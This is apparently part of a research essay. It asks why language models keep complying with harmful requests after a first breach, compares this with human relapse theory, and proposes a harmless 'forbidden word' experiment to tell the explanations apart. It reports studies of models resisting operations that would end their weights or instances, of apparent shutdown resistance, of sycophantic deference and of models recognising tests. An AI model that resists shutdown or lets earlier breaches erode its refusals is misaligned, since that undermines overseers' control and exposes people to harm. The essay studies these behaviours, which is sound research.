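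Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that a context effect is not a rival explanation, because everything a model writes depends on its context. They add that small and seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's answers dramatically, and that explaining those changes does not require a self.

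They also repeated the first study three times, with the essay written either by the model or by the user, using the chat interface, then direct access to the model, and finally a single block of text that labelled the author. In every version, the ratings followed the essay, whoever had written it. This fits the large shift without choice, though the effect may have differed in size between versions. The result doesn't justify their broader claim that a model can't meaningfully distinguish its own text from a user's. Chat models receive a label for each speaker, and in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 stopped favouring an earlier answer when told that another model had given it.

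Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their data do not affect the main finding. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny treating the model as human and present new data that they say invalidate Cummins and colleagues' evidence. They stress that mimicking human dissonance doesn't make a model sentient. Even if the new data show that authorship matters, the original comparison of choice and no choice still has the wording problem.

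An experiment on moral dilemmas shows how serious that problem could be for GPT-4o. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) asked models to place themselves on a seven-point scale between two options, then suggested a position they had not preferred. When the prompt introduced this position with "Note that" and called it "your" previous answer, GPT-4o switched to favouring it over its real choice 81% of the time. The figure was 24% with "your" but without "Note that", and 11% with neither. GPT-4o's response to "your" therefore depended heavily on "Note that", a phrase that carries no information about whose answer it was.

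However, sensitivity to wording doesn't rule out a self, because people are sensitive to wording too. *Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance* (Hagège, Chammat and colleagues, 2018) describes earlier work in which people who chose between two things they liked about equally came to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less. In the 2018 study, reading quotations that praised being consistent or inconsistent altered the size of this change. Unlike "Note that", those quotations concern the self.

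GPT-4o may also have recognised a famous experiment, since its training text probably described many studies of this kind and their results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested whether models go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, as about a third of people did in Solomon Asch's experiments. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt presented an ordinary group task, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment. It sometimes gave the right answer first, then replaced it with the group's answer.

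Lehr and colleagues did not name the experiment in their prompts, and an unnamed version of Asch's task, at least, had no effect. If GPT-4o had been reproducing the textbook result, it should also have changed its ratings very little when it was given no choice. It could still have recognized the experiment from the phrase "freely choose", which is typical of such studies, and that could explain why its ratings shifted more when it had a choice. Bose did not test a dissonance experiment.

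### What the choice effect supports

The choice experiment resembles a test of whether compelled breaches affect a model less than free ones. Suppose an admirer of Putin, given a choice, would write the positive essay 90% of the time and a critic 45%. A freely written positive essay then doubles the odds that its author is an admirer. If both would obey an order to write it, an essay written under orders leaves the odds unchanged. Strict character inference therefore predicts a shift only with choice, while simple pattern continuation predicts the same shift with or without it. GPT-4o's result falls between the two predictions, closer to pattern continuation.

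A looser form of character inference fits better, because human observers don't fully account for orders either. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and judge what the writers really thought. Readers assumed that the writers more or less meant what they wrote, even when they knew the writers had not chosen their side, and this assumption was stronger when the writers had chosen. If a model reads a transcript the way those people read the essays, its ratings should shift even without choice and shift further with it, as GPT-4o's did.

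Those readers were judging strangers, so such a result is not evidence of self-attribution. To test for self-attribution, researchers would need to vary both the choice and the author, and check whether choice matters more when the model wrote the essay. Lehr and colleagues' original experiment varied only choice, and the letter varied only authorship. A fair test would also need several wordings of each version, including polite orders and curt offers, to show that any effect comes from the choice rather than the wording.

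The published exchange is about GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and related work suggests that newer models may react differently. When Wang and Koch attributed a suggested position to GPT-4o itself, the model adopted it 91% of the time, compared with 44% when they attributed it to the user and 17% when they attributed it to another AI. The five newer models also adopted positions attributed to themselves more often than those attributed to another AI, but the gap was much smaller, from 5 points for GPT-5.4 to 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max. These positions were on dilemmas with no right answer, where a model has more reason to defer to its supposed earlier judgement than it has to repeat a harmful answer.

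Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*. They had Gemma 2 play invented people in simulations of classic experiments, including the one in which students lie about a boring task. Characters given no special instructions never changed their attitudes. Characters did change their attitudes, as people had in the original studies, when the program first took them through reasoning steps based on Festinger's theory, Bem's theory or a later theory by Elliot Aronson that restricts dissonance to threats to a person's self-image.

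The researchers had to repeatedly adjust the simulations by hand to get stable results, so the study shows that such reasoning can produce the effect, but not that models reason this way on their own. All three theories produced the human pattern, so the pattern alone can't show which kind of reasoning a model used.

### Comparing people and models part by part

In Marlatt and Gordon's account of relapse, people explain the lapse to themselves, have feelings about it, lose confidence and decide to give up, though some recover instead. Of these parts, the explanation has the strongest evidence for a counterpart in language models. GPT-4o's ratings depended partly on whether an order could explain its essay, and how readily Gemma 3 changed an answer depended on whose answer it was.

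These experiments tested only whether the cause lies inside or outside the speaker. The human theory also requires the person to see the cause as lasting and as affecting the rest of life, which none of the experiments tested. Armstrong did find that a first answer affects a second, different question, but he always placed the first answer in the model's own turn, so his results can't show whether it matters that the answer was the model's own. The effect also occurred in three models without chat training, which had no trained Assistant persona to protect. The human evidence is also uncertain on this point, since what smokers blamed for a lapse did not predict whether they relapsed.

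There is no comparable evidence that models have feelings, such as the discomfort that drives attitude change in Festinger's theory. A model's apology after a harmful answer is not evidence of discomfort, because training text is full of apologies and developers reward polite ones. Better evidence would be an internal state that appears after a harmful answer and changes the next one, if blocking that state removes the change. Even then, guilt might not increase compliance, since the smokers in Kirchner's study tended to take longer to lapse again when their guilt rose.

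Confidence was the part of the theory that held up best among smokers, and a related belief can change what a model does. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes ten open-weight models trained only on the immediate reactions of someone with one core belief. On factual questions they could answer correctly, models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. The effect remained when the models played another role. But the belief came from training rather than from one bad answer in a conversation, and it led the models to answer fewer questions. A model with this general self-doubt might refuse more harmful requests, whereas drinkers drink more when they lose confidence in their ability to refuse alcohol.

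After a lapse, the confidence that matters is the person's expectation of resisting next time. A smoker's expectation is separate from smoking the next cigarette, and either may or may not influence the other. Under character inference, a model's expectation and behavior are almost the same thing, because the model writes what it predicts the assistant will write. A model that predicts this assistant will comply therefore tends to comply, without any discouragement or desire to give up.

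A decision to give up on refusing would be easier to detect in models that write out their reasoning. After a first harmful answer, such a model might write that refusing is now pointless. That would resemble a dieter who thinks the day is already ruined, but it could also be a sensible judgement about risk if the first answer had already revealed everything dangerous. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need a second request whose answer adds a new danger. A model that still wrote that its record was already spoiled would be much closer to the dieter. So far, the evidence for continued compliance comes mainly from models' answers, which don't show whether the models decided to abandon a rule.

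People and models differ most obviously in how they recover from a breach. A user can undo a model's breach completely by opening a new conversation, provided no memory feature carries the old text over, whereas a smoker who lapses can't erase the cigarette. But the effect of a past choice on a person can also depend on memory. In work described by Hagège and colleagues, people's preferences, including those of patients with amnesia, changed only for items they correctly remembered choosing or rejecting.

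Within a conversation, a good argument can often undo the effect of a supposed earlier answer. After models adopted a position that Wang and Koch suggested, the researchers argued for the models' original choice. Seven of the eight models then kept the suggested position only 26–47% of the time, while the smallest, Qwen-2.5, kept it 86% of the time. For GPT-4o, the rate was about 24% whether the position had supposedly come from the model itself, the user or another AI. If self-attribution explained the effect, the position attributed to the model should have lasted longer. However, the comparison includes only cases in which the model had already adopted the suggested position. The few positions it accepted from another AI may have been unusually persuasive to it, which could hide a difference.

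### What each account makes of the likeness

How much models resemble people after a lapse depends on which explanation of continued compliance is right. The table lists what each explanation, by itself, implies about each part of the human reaction.

| Part of the human reaction | Pattern continuation | Character inference | Self-attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the lapse | No counterpart | The model judges the assistant as an observer would | The model judges itself |
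| Guilt or discomfort | No counterpart | Not needed | Possible, but not implied |
| Lower confidence in refusing | Compliance becomes more likely, with no view of the speaker | The model expects the assistant to comply | The model expects itself to comply |
| Deciding to give up | No counterpart | Not needed | Possible, but not implied |
| Recovery | Other text outweighs the breach | New evidence suggests a careful assistant | The model revises its view of itself |

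Under pattern continuation, the model resembles a person only in the outward sequence of one lapse followed by more. Calling this a relapse would describe the transcript without explaining it.

Character inference resembles Bem's self-perception theory, because it holds that the model infers the assistant's character from its behaviour, as a stranger would. Simulations by Matyas and colleagues show that a model can make such inferences without identifying with the speaker. In one example, the model inferred the attitudes of an invented participant, Priya, who had been offered $5 to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable.

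Bem's theory seems to explain people best when an act doesn't clash with a firm commitment. If models infer their character from their earlier answers in a similar way, those answers should affect how they respond to borderline requests more than to requests that training has taught them firmly to refuse. This fits both the effect of invented histories on ambiguous cybersecurity requests and the failure of three harmful actions to sway the most thoroughly trained models. Pattern continuation could explain the same contrast, though, because an example can more easily change a choice that is nearly balanced.

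Self-attribution would bring models closer to the abstinence violation effect, since the conclusion would be about the model itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) offers evidence that such conclusions can affect behaviour. Researchers trained models to identify with different things, such as their weights or a single running instance, using text that contained no preferences, intentions or actions. Models trained to identify with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject an operation that would end those weights. Models trained to identify with an instance were 52 points more likely to reject one that would end the instance. The trained models did not become more protective of everything, and often became more willing to allow changes to things they didn't identify with.

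A model's view of what it is can therefore affect choices that training never demonstrated. But the researchers taught the models this view directly, whereas a harmful answer would have to change a model's view of itself within one conversation. Even if it did, that would only give the model an explanation for its lapse. The model could conclude that it is the sort of assistant that complies, yet not feel guilty or decide that its rules are no longer worth keeping. Researchers would need separate evidence for the guilt and for the decision.

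### If human relapse is partly habit

This comparison assumes that human relapse depends on what people think of themselves, and the evidence for that is mixed. Even smokers who lapsed on researchers' instructions relapsed faster, and self-blame did not predict who relapsed. If craving and habit cause much of human relapse and self-blame only accompanies it, pattern continuation may resemble human relapse more closely than it first appears to.

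Models and people would be alike in how newly learned restraint gives way to older behaviour. A smoker who has just quit has a few weeks' practice in refusing cigarettes and years of practice in smoking them. Chat models also learn to refuse after pretraining on text in which questions usually get answers, and developers keep rewarding them for answering ordinary requests. A first harmful answer might bring back the habit of answering, much as a first cigarette brings back an old routine.

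Continued compliance still differs from a smoking habit in large ways. A smoker forms the habit through thousands of repetitions, whereas a conversation doesn't change a model's weights. Nicotine also makes the brain crave more, while a harmful answer involves no drug. And the model learned to continue patterns from text that other people wrote on many subjects, not from its own past harmful answers.

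Habit and self-perception can also work together. A smoker might light a second cigarette out of routine and only later decide that she has failed, which makes it harder to quit again. Similarly, a model could give a second harmful answer because it is continuing the pattern of the earlier text, and the two answers together could then suggest that the assistant is lax. In that case, persuading the smoker that the first cigarette reveals nothing about her would not prevent the second, but it might prevent later ones. The same would be true of giving the model an innocent explanation of its first harmful answer.

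## An experiment that would decide

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) reviewed research that describes AI failures in human terms, such as deception or self-preservation, and concluded that many claims in that research need stronger evidence. They distinguish between evidence of what a model does, evidence of what its behaviour leads to, and evidence of why it behaves that way. The claim that a model keeps complying because of what it has inferred about itself is about why, so by their standard it needs interventions that also test rival explanations.

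Each experiment on continued compliance so far has changed only one or two of the relevant factors. This section proposes an experiment that would change them together. Its numbers are planning figures, not results.

### A rule that is safe to break

The model plays the assistant at a museum's help desk. The museum is running a treasure hunt whose answer is "blue", so the assistant must never say that word. It must also never say "Tuesday", the day of a surprise party for a colleague. Visitors ask short questions, and the assistant replies with one word or says "pass".

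In half the runs, the hunt's answer is "blue". A visitor asks whether a sapphire is blue or green, and the assistant commits the breach if it says "blue". In the matched harmless conversation, the visitor asks the same about an emerald and the assistant says "green", which the rules allow. Both replies are true and one word long, and the questions are nearly the same. In the other half of the runs, the hunt's answer is "green", so each exchange serves equally often as the breach and as the harmless answer.

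Even with the colours swapped, an assistant that has just said "blue" may simply repeat it. A next question whose answer is "Tuesday" is therefore more informative. In both conversations, the assistant has answered a question instead of passing, so a habit of answering would carry over equally from each. The assistant has ignored the museum's rules only in the conversation with the breach.

It is also worth controlling for oddness, because a breach is unusual as well as forbidden. After Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and similar subjects, 5.9% of its coherent replies counted as misaligned. A few conversations should therefore have a first answer that is odd but permitted, such as "grün" to a visitor who asked in English.

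Researchers could publish all the material in this experiment because none of it is dangerous. Salmani and Lewis had to withhold their prompts and conversation logs to limit misuse, which makes their results harder for others to check.

The museum experiment is less realistic than one that uses harmful requests. Developers train models at length to refuse those requests, whereas the museum's rule is only an instruction at the top of the conversation, so the model has less training to overcome. Breaking the rule also suggests carelessness at worst, so the model has less to infer about the assistant. If breaking it had no effect, a harmful answer still might. If it did have an effect, the same process could occur after harmful answers, but it might not be what causes the model to keep complying.

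### What to vary

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Who gave the first answer | The model in its own earlier turn; a pasted record naming the model; the same record naming another assistant built on the same model; the same record naming a human clerk |
| Circumstances | Chosen; ordered; chosen and then disowned |
| Next question | Calls for the same forbidden word or the other one, in similar or different phrasing |
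| First answer | Breach or matched harmless answer |

Combining every version with every other gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 96 kinds of conversation, or cells.

The experiment includes pasted records because, as Liu and colleagues point out, their assistant histories and tool outputs differed in conversation structure as well as in author. The three records differ only in the few words that name the speaker. Comparing the model's own turn with the record that names the model as the speaker shows how much structure matters.

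The model should generate the first answers itself. Armstrong inserted the first answers in his experiment and lists this as a limitation, since a generated answer might have a different effect. Researchers can still reuse a generated answer by pasting it back word for word after the same preceding text. The model then receives the same input as if the conversation had continued, leaving aside any private reasoning. Researchers should also assign the next question at random. Otherwise, a model that gives harmful answers to easy-looking questions might get more of them, and fixed differences in risk would again look like an effect of the breach.

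The wording of the choice needs the most care. Lehr and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice in a prompt that was also a polite appeal for help, so their result may partly reflect the appeal. At the museum, the information comes in a note after the answer, and neither version of the note contains a request. One version says that the desk's software left the reply open and would have accepted "pass". The other says that the software required the correct colour and would not have accepted "pass". The second version describes an order that no assistant could have disobeyed, because obeying an order that a careful assistant might have refused would still be some evidence of character.

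The notes may still affect the model in their own right. The harmless conversations carry the same notes, so researchers can subtract this effect:

choice effect = (breach − harmless, when chosen) − (breach − harmless, when ordered)

Each term is the log-odds that the model says the forbidden word at the next question. If the note about "pass" makes the model more cautious in general, it does so after both "green" and "blue", so the subtraction removes that effect.

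In the disowned version, the speaker adds, "I should not have said that word." If the answer was harmless, the speaker instead expresses regret for answering so quickly. The remark about the word also reminds the model of the rule, which could restore good behaviour without changing the model's view of anyone. The final message therefore restates both rules in every conversation and says that "pass" is acceptable.

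Apart from that reminder, the final message contains only the visitor's question, which must be identical across the conversations being compared. Lu and colleagues found that the latest user message largely determined how close a model was to its Assistant persona, so even a small change to that message could outweigh the effect of the breach. Before looking at compliance, researchers should also measure how similar each next question is to the first, for instance with Armstrong's comparison of activation directions. Otherwise they could choose a degree of similarity that suits the result.

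### What to measure

The main measure is the log-odds of compliance, counting the forbidden word as compliance and any other reply as refusal. A rise in compliance from 30% to 40% increases the log-odds by 0.44, from −0.85 to −0.41. With an open-weight model, researchers can read word probabilities directly, adding together those of variants with and without a capital letter or a leading space, as Armstrong did. A false reply that keeps the rule, such as calling a clear sky green, should be recorded separately.

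Next, researchers should ask the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how carefully the assistant follows the museum's rules. They should ask in a separate copy of the conversation, because otherwise the rating would become part of the context and might influence the next answer. The question itself could also shift the persona, since Lu and colleagues found that prompts pushing a model to reflect on its own processes moved it away from the Assistant.

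In another copy, the model should say whether the rules still apply. Gupta and colleagues describe how apparent resistance to shutdown came largely from ambiguous instructions and a drive to finish the task. Similarly, a model at the museum that sees someone say "blue" without consequences may conclude that the hunt is over, which is an inference about the rule rather than the speaker.

In the prediction control, the model reads a record of another speaker's first answer, then the next visitor's question, and predicts that speaker's reply. The measure is again the log-odds of the forbidden word. The experiment compares how much these predicted log-odds rise after a breach with how much the model's own compliance rises. It compares rises instead of levels because the model may expect a human clerk to be less careful than an assistant from the start.

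The last measure is movement along an activation direction for carelessness about rules. Researchers should build this direction from unrelated examples of assistants that follow or ignore instructions, and fix the direction and the layer before the main experiment. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) shows how to combine such measures by recording a reply's average projection onto the trait direction alongside a rating of the reply and the model's choice in the game. In the museum experiment, the reading has to come earlier, just before the first word of the next reply, because a reply that breaks a rule could raise the reading through its own content.

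A direction also needs testing on text that lacks the trait it is meant to detect. Gupta and colleagues tried two published lie detectors of this kind on honest material, including open sarcasm and translations of deceptive lines, and the detectors often gave false positives. A direction for carelessness might likewise give a false positive when an assistant is merely translating a sentence about breaking rules.

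### What a self-description is worth

Models' descriptions of themselves can be a poor guide to what they do. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 chat models standard personality questionnaires and then tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and giving in to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction found in people, against 50% expected by chance. Telling the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-rated agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on how often they gave in. Some larger models matched the human direction more often, but only the largest Qwen model, at 82%, was clearly above chance.

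This is a severe test, because the tasks were only loosely related to the questionnaires. A model can rate itself as kind and cooperative and still disagree with a user about a moral dilemma, without either answer being wrong. The museum question is much narrower, since it concerns the rules the model is about to keep or break.

Narrow self-descriptions can be accurate. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose the riskier option in multiple-choice questions that never used words such as "risk". When asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the trained model answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. A version trained on the safer options always answered "cautious". The prompts contained no examples of the models' choices, so the models must have learned something in training that they could put into words.

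But the risk-loving models also tended to describe other people as risk-loving, such as a user's friend Lucy. Betley and colleagues largely removed this spillover, even for people not mentioned in training, by adding training questions in which six other people made ordinary choices. A low self-rating after a breach could be a similar spillover, so researchers also have to collect ratings of the other assistant and the clerk.

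The philosopher Zakharova makes a deeper objection in *Missing the Subject*. People who feel hungry can be wrong about the feeling, but they can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is someone else. A language model that judges itself by its transcript could be wrong about whose state it is judging. She compares it to someone who writes a paragraph about elephants and then tries to work out from the style whether they were anxious. This isn't introspection, because they could judge a stranger's paragraph equally well.

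Zakharova's argument counts against treating "I am careless about rules" as self-knowledge, but not against character inference, which requires only an outside reading of the transcript. She suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than other models' output. The pasted records allow a related comparison, in which the exchange stays the same and only the name changes. A difference in ratings would support self-attribution, but it would not show that the label refers to a self, because the model would have learned whose answer it was from the label in the text.

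Self-descriptions should therefore carry less weight than behaviour. If a model rates itself as careless after a breach but then follows the rules, the rating does not help explain continued compliance with harmful requests.

### Cancelling the shift

Suppose the breach moves the model along the carelessness direction and also makes it more likely to say "Tuesday". To find out whether the first change causes the second, researchers can leave the breach in the text and undo the movement inside the model:

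h ← h − (h·v − m) v

Here h is the model's list of activations, v is the direction scaled to length one, and m is the average projection onto v at the same point after the matched harmless answer. The formula sets the projection to what it would have been without the breach and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. Armstrong used the same operation, with a reference value taken from ordinary text.

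If compliance is 30% after a harmless answer, 40% after a breach, and 32% after a breach with the shift cancelled, then about four-fifths of the rise in log-odds depended on the shift. Researchers should also add the shift to a harmless conversation. If the shift affects compliance, compliance should rise even without a breach.

Compliance could fall simply because almost any disturbance might make a model say "pass", so the test needs control directions that should have no effect. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used random directions and directions computed from the same examples as the real ones, but with each example's label given a 50% chance of being flipped. The real directions changed the trait 3–10 times as much as either control. The carelessness direction might also overlap with the general refusal direction, in which case cancelling it would simply make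 the model refuse more. Researchers can subtract the overlapping part first, much as *Social Priors* (2026) removed the Assistant Axis from its persona directions.

The model must also still work. When Armstrong removed his direction everywhere in Gemma-2-27B, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose to 15 times its normal level. When he left the first token of the text untouched, perplexity rose by only 10%, and by at most 1.3% in the other 18 chat models. But three of those models still changed their yes-or-no answers to more than a fifth of the questions when he asked each question on its own. A model can therefore write fluently and still have lost something the experiment needs. At the museum, it should still answer that an emerald is green when the rules allow it, stay on the visitor's topic, and pass on permitted questions no more often than before.

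The cancellation may fail. In *Social Priors*, steering a model along persona directions changed the amount of money it gave away by at most $0.24, compared with a natural gap of $1.66. Gupta and colleagues note that the best direction for predicting a behaviour often differs from the best one for controlling it, so a direction could still be useful as a detector after a failed intervention. But the failure would weaken the claim that the direction causes the behaviour. Liu and colleagues drew the same conclusion when their steering failed.

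### How many answers

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise from 30% to 40%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding the rise if it is real. The number of independent answers they need in each cell is

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.4 and p is their average, 0.35. This gives about 356.

Ten answers to the same question are not independent, however, because the model complies with some questions more often than others. If answers that share a question have a correlation of 0.3, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, to about 1,320, or 132 questions with ten answers each. Collecting more answers per question hardly helps, since researchers would still need about 107 questions even if they read the exact probabilities, which is equivalent to collecting unlimited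 answers.

The 96 cells need about 127,000 one-word replies per model in total, which is a modest amount of computing. Every cell uses the same questions, so differences in question difficulty largely cancel out and the comparisons are more precise than these figures indicate.

The experiment needs still more answers for two reasons. First, the choice effect is a difference between two differences, so detecting a 10-point effect takes about twice as many answers per cell as detecting a simple difference of that size. Second, several predictions are that two effects will be equal, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove equality. With 1,320 answers per cell, the margin of error on a simple difference is about 7 points either way, so the true difference could be 5 points even if the measured difference is zero. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 7,100 answers per cell.

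The work would go in this order:

1. Run a pilot on several open-weight models from different developers. Adjust how firmly the instructions state the rules until the model breaks them about 30% of the time after a harmless answer.
2. Fix the activation direction, the similarity scores, the main comparisons and the largest difference that will count as negligible. Publish them, and discard the pilot data.
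3. Compare a breach with a harmless answer in the model's own earlier turn, with the reply left open. If compliance doesn't rise, stop, because there is nothing to explain.
4. Run the remaining cells and collect the descriptions and forecasts in separate copies.
5. Cancel the shift, using questions that played no part in finding the direction.
6. Train a model to keep the museum's rules without being told them, so that the restraint is in its weights, and repeat the main comparisons. A developer's safety staff could then repeat them with requests that the model normally refuses.

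### Which results would favour which account

If a breach makes the model say "blue" again but not "Tuesday", and the effect weakens as the questions become less similar, pattern continuation is enough to explain the result. If the effect carries over to "Tuesday", it is harder to interpret, because the model may have picked up a more abstract pattern, that forbidden words get said in this conversation. We then have to interpret the results of the ordered breaches and the cancellation together.

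| Effect of an ordered breach | After cancelling the shift | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | Effect disappears | Character inference |
| Close to zero | Effect remains | Probably character inference, with the character represented somewhere the direction misses |
| Same as a chosen breach | Effect remains | Pattern continuation |
| Same as a chosen breach | Effect disappears | Character inference that takes no account of orders |
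| About half that of a chosen breach | About half remains | A mixture of the two |

The fourth row is the least certain, because the direction might be tracking the abstract pattern. If the clerk's breach affects the model's next answer as much as the assistant's does, the model is probably not inferring anything about a particular speaker. It may instead have inferred that the rules no longer apply, and its answer when asked about the rules should show whether it has.

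The mixture in the last row needs both results because people infer character even from acts done under orders. If an ordered breach has half the usual effect but cancelling the shift removes all of it, the likelier explanation is that the model makes the same inference. If a similar share of the effect remains in both tests, that share is a rough estimate of how much is pattern continuation. A single percentage would be misleading if the shares differ.

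To support self-attribution, the experiment must also show that a record has a larger effect when it names the model than when it names another assistant built on the same model. This difference should be larger for chosen breaches than for ordered ones, and the model's own compliance should rise by a different amount than it forecasts for the other assistant. Each label needs several wordings, because Wang and Koch found that GPT-4o responded differently to a position depending on whether the prompt framed it as a suggestion, an instruction or a memory. If the two records have the same effect in every wording, the model may still infer a character from the transcript, but there is no sign that it matters who committed the breach.

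### What could spoil the result

One-word replies avoid most scoring errors, because a simple program can check for the forbidden word. The later repeats with real refusals will need an automatic judge. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A judge as accurate as the one Liu and colleagues used, which caught 85% of bad replies and wrongly flagged 1% of good ones, would shrink a true difference of 10 points to 8.4, so the experiment would need about 470 independent answers per cell instead of 356. A judge that was stricter with some cells than others would be worse, because it could create a difference where none exists. People who don't know which cell a reply came from should therefore score a sample from every cell.

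A model may also notice that it is in an experiment. A ban on the word "blue" looks contrived, which is the reason for the treasure hunt. If the model's reasoning mentions a test in some runs, it is safer to keep those runs and report how often such remarks occur in each cell, because discarding them would bring back the selection problem. In Kaplan's study, such remarks were much more common after harmful examples than after correct ones. If the same happened here, discarding those runs would remove more of the breach conversations than of the harmless ones, and the conversations removed would not be a random sample. Gupta and colleagues would also treat "the model recognised the test" as a hypothesis that needs its own evidence. One way to get it is to tell the model in some conversations that it is being tested, and see whether its answers change in the same way.

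Finally, a breach can't raise compliance much if the model already complies nearly every time. The rise of 0.44 in log-odds that takes compliance from 30% to 40% would take it only from 95% to 96.7%. Two speakers with different effects would then look alike, which may have happened with Gemini in the experiment on assistant turns and tool output. The opposite problem arises near zero, where most models start on harmful requests. The pilot should keep the museum's figures away from both ends, and the researchers should decide beforehand whether to measure differences in percentages or in log-odds, because near either end a difference can appear on only one of the two scales.
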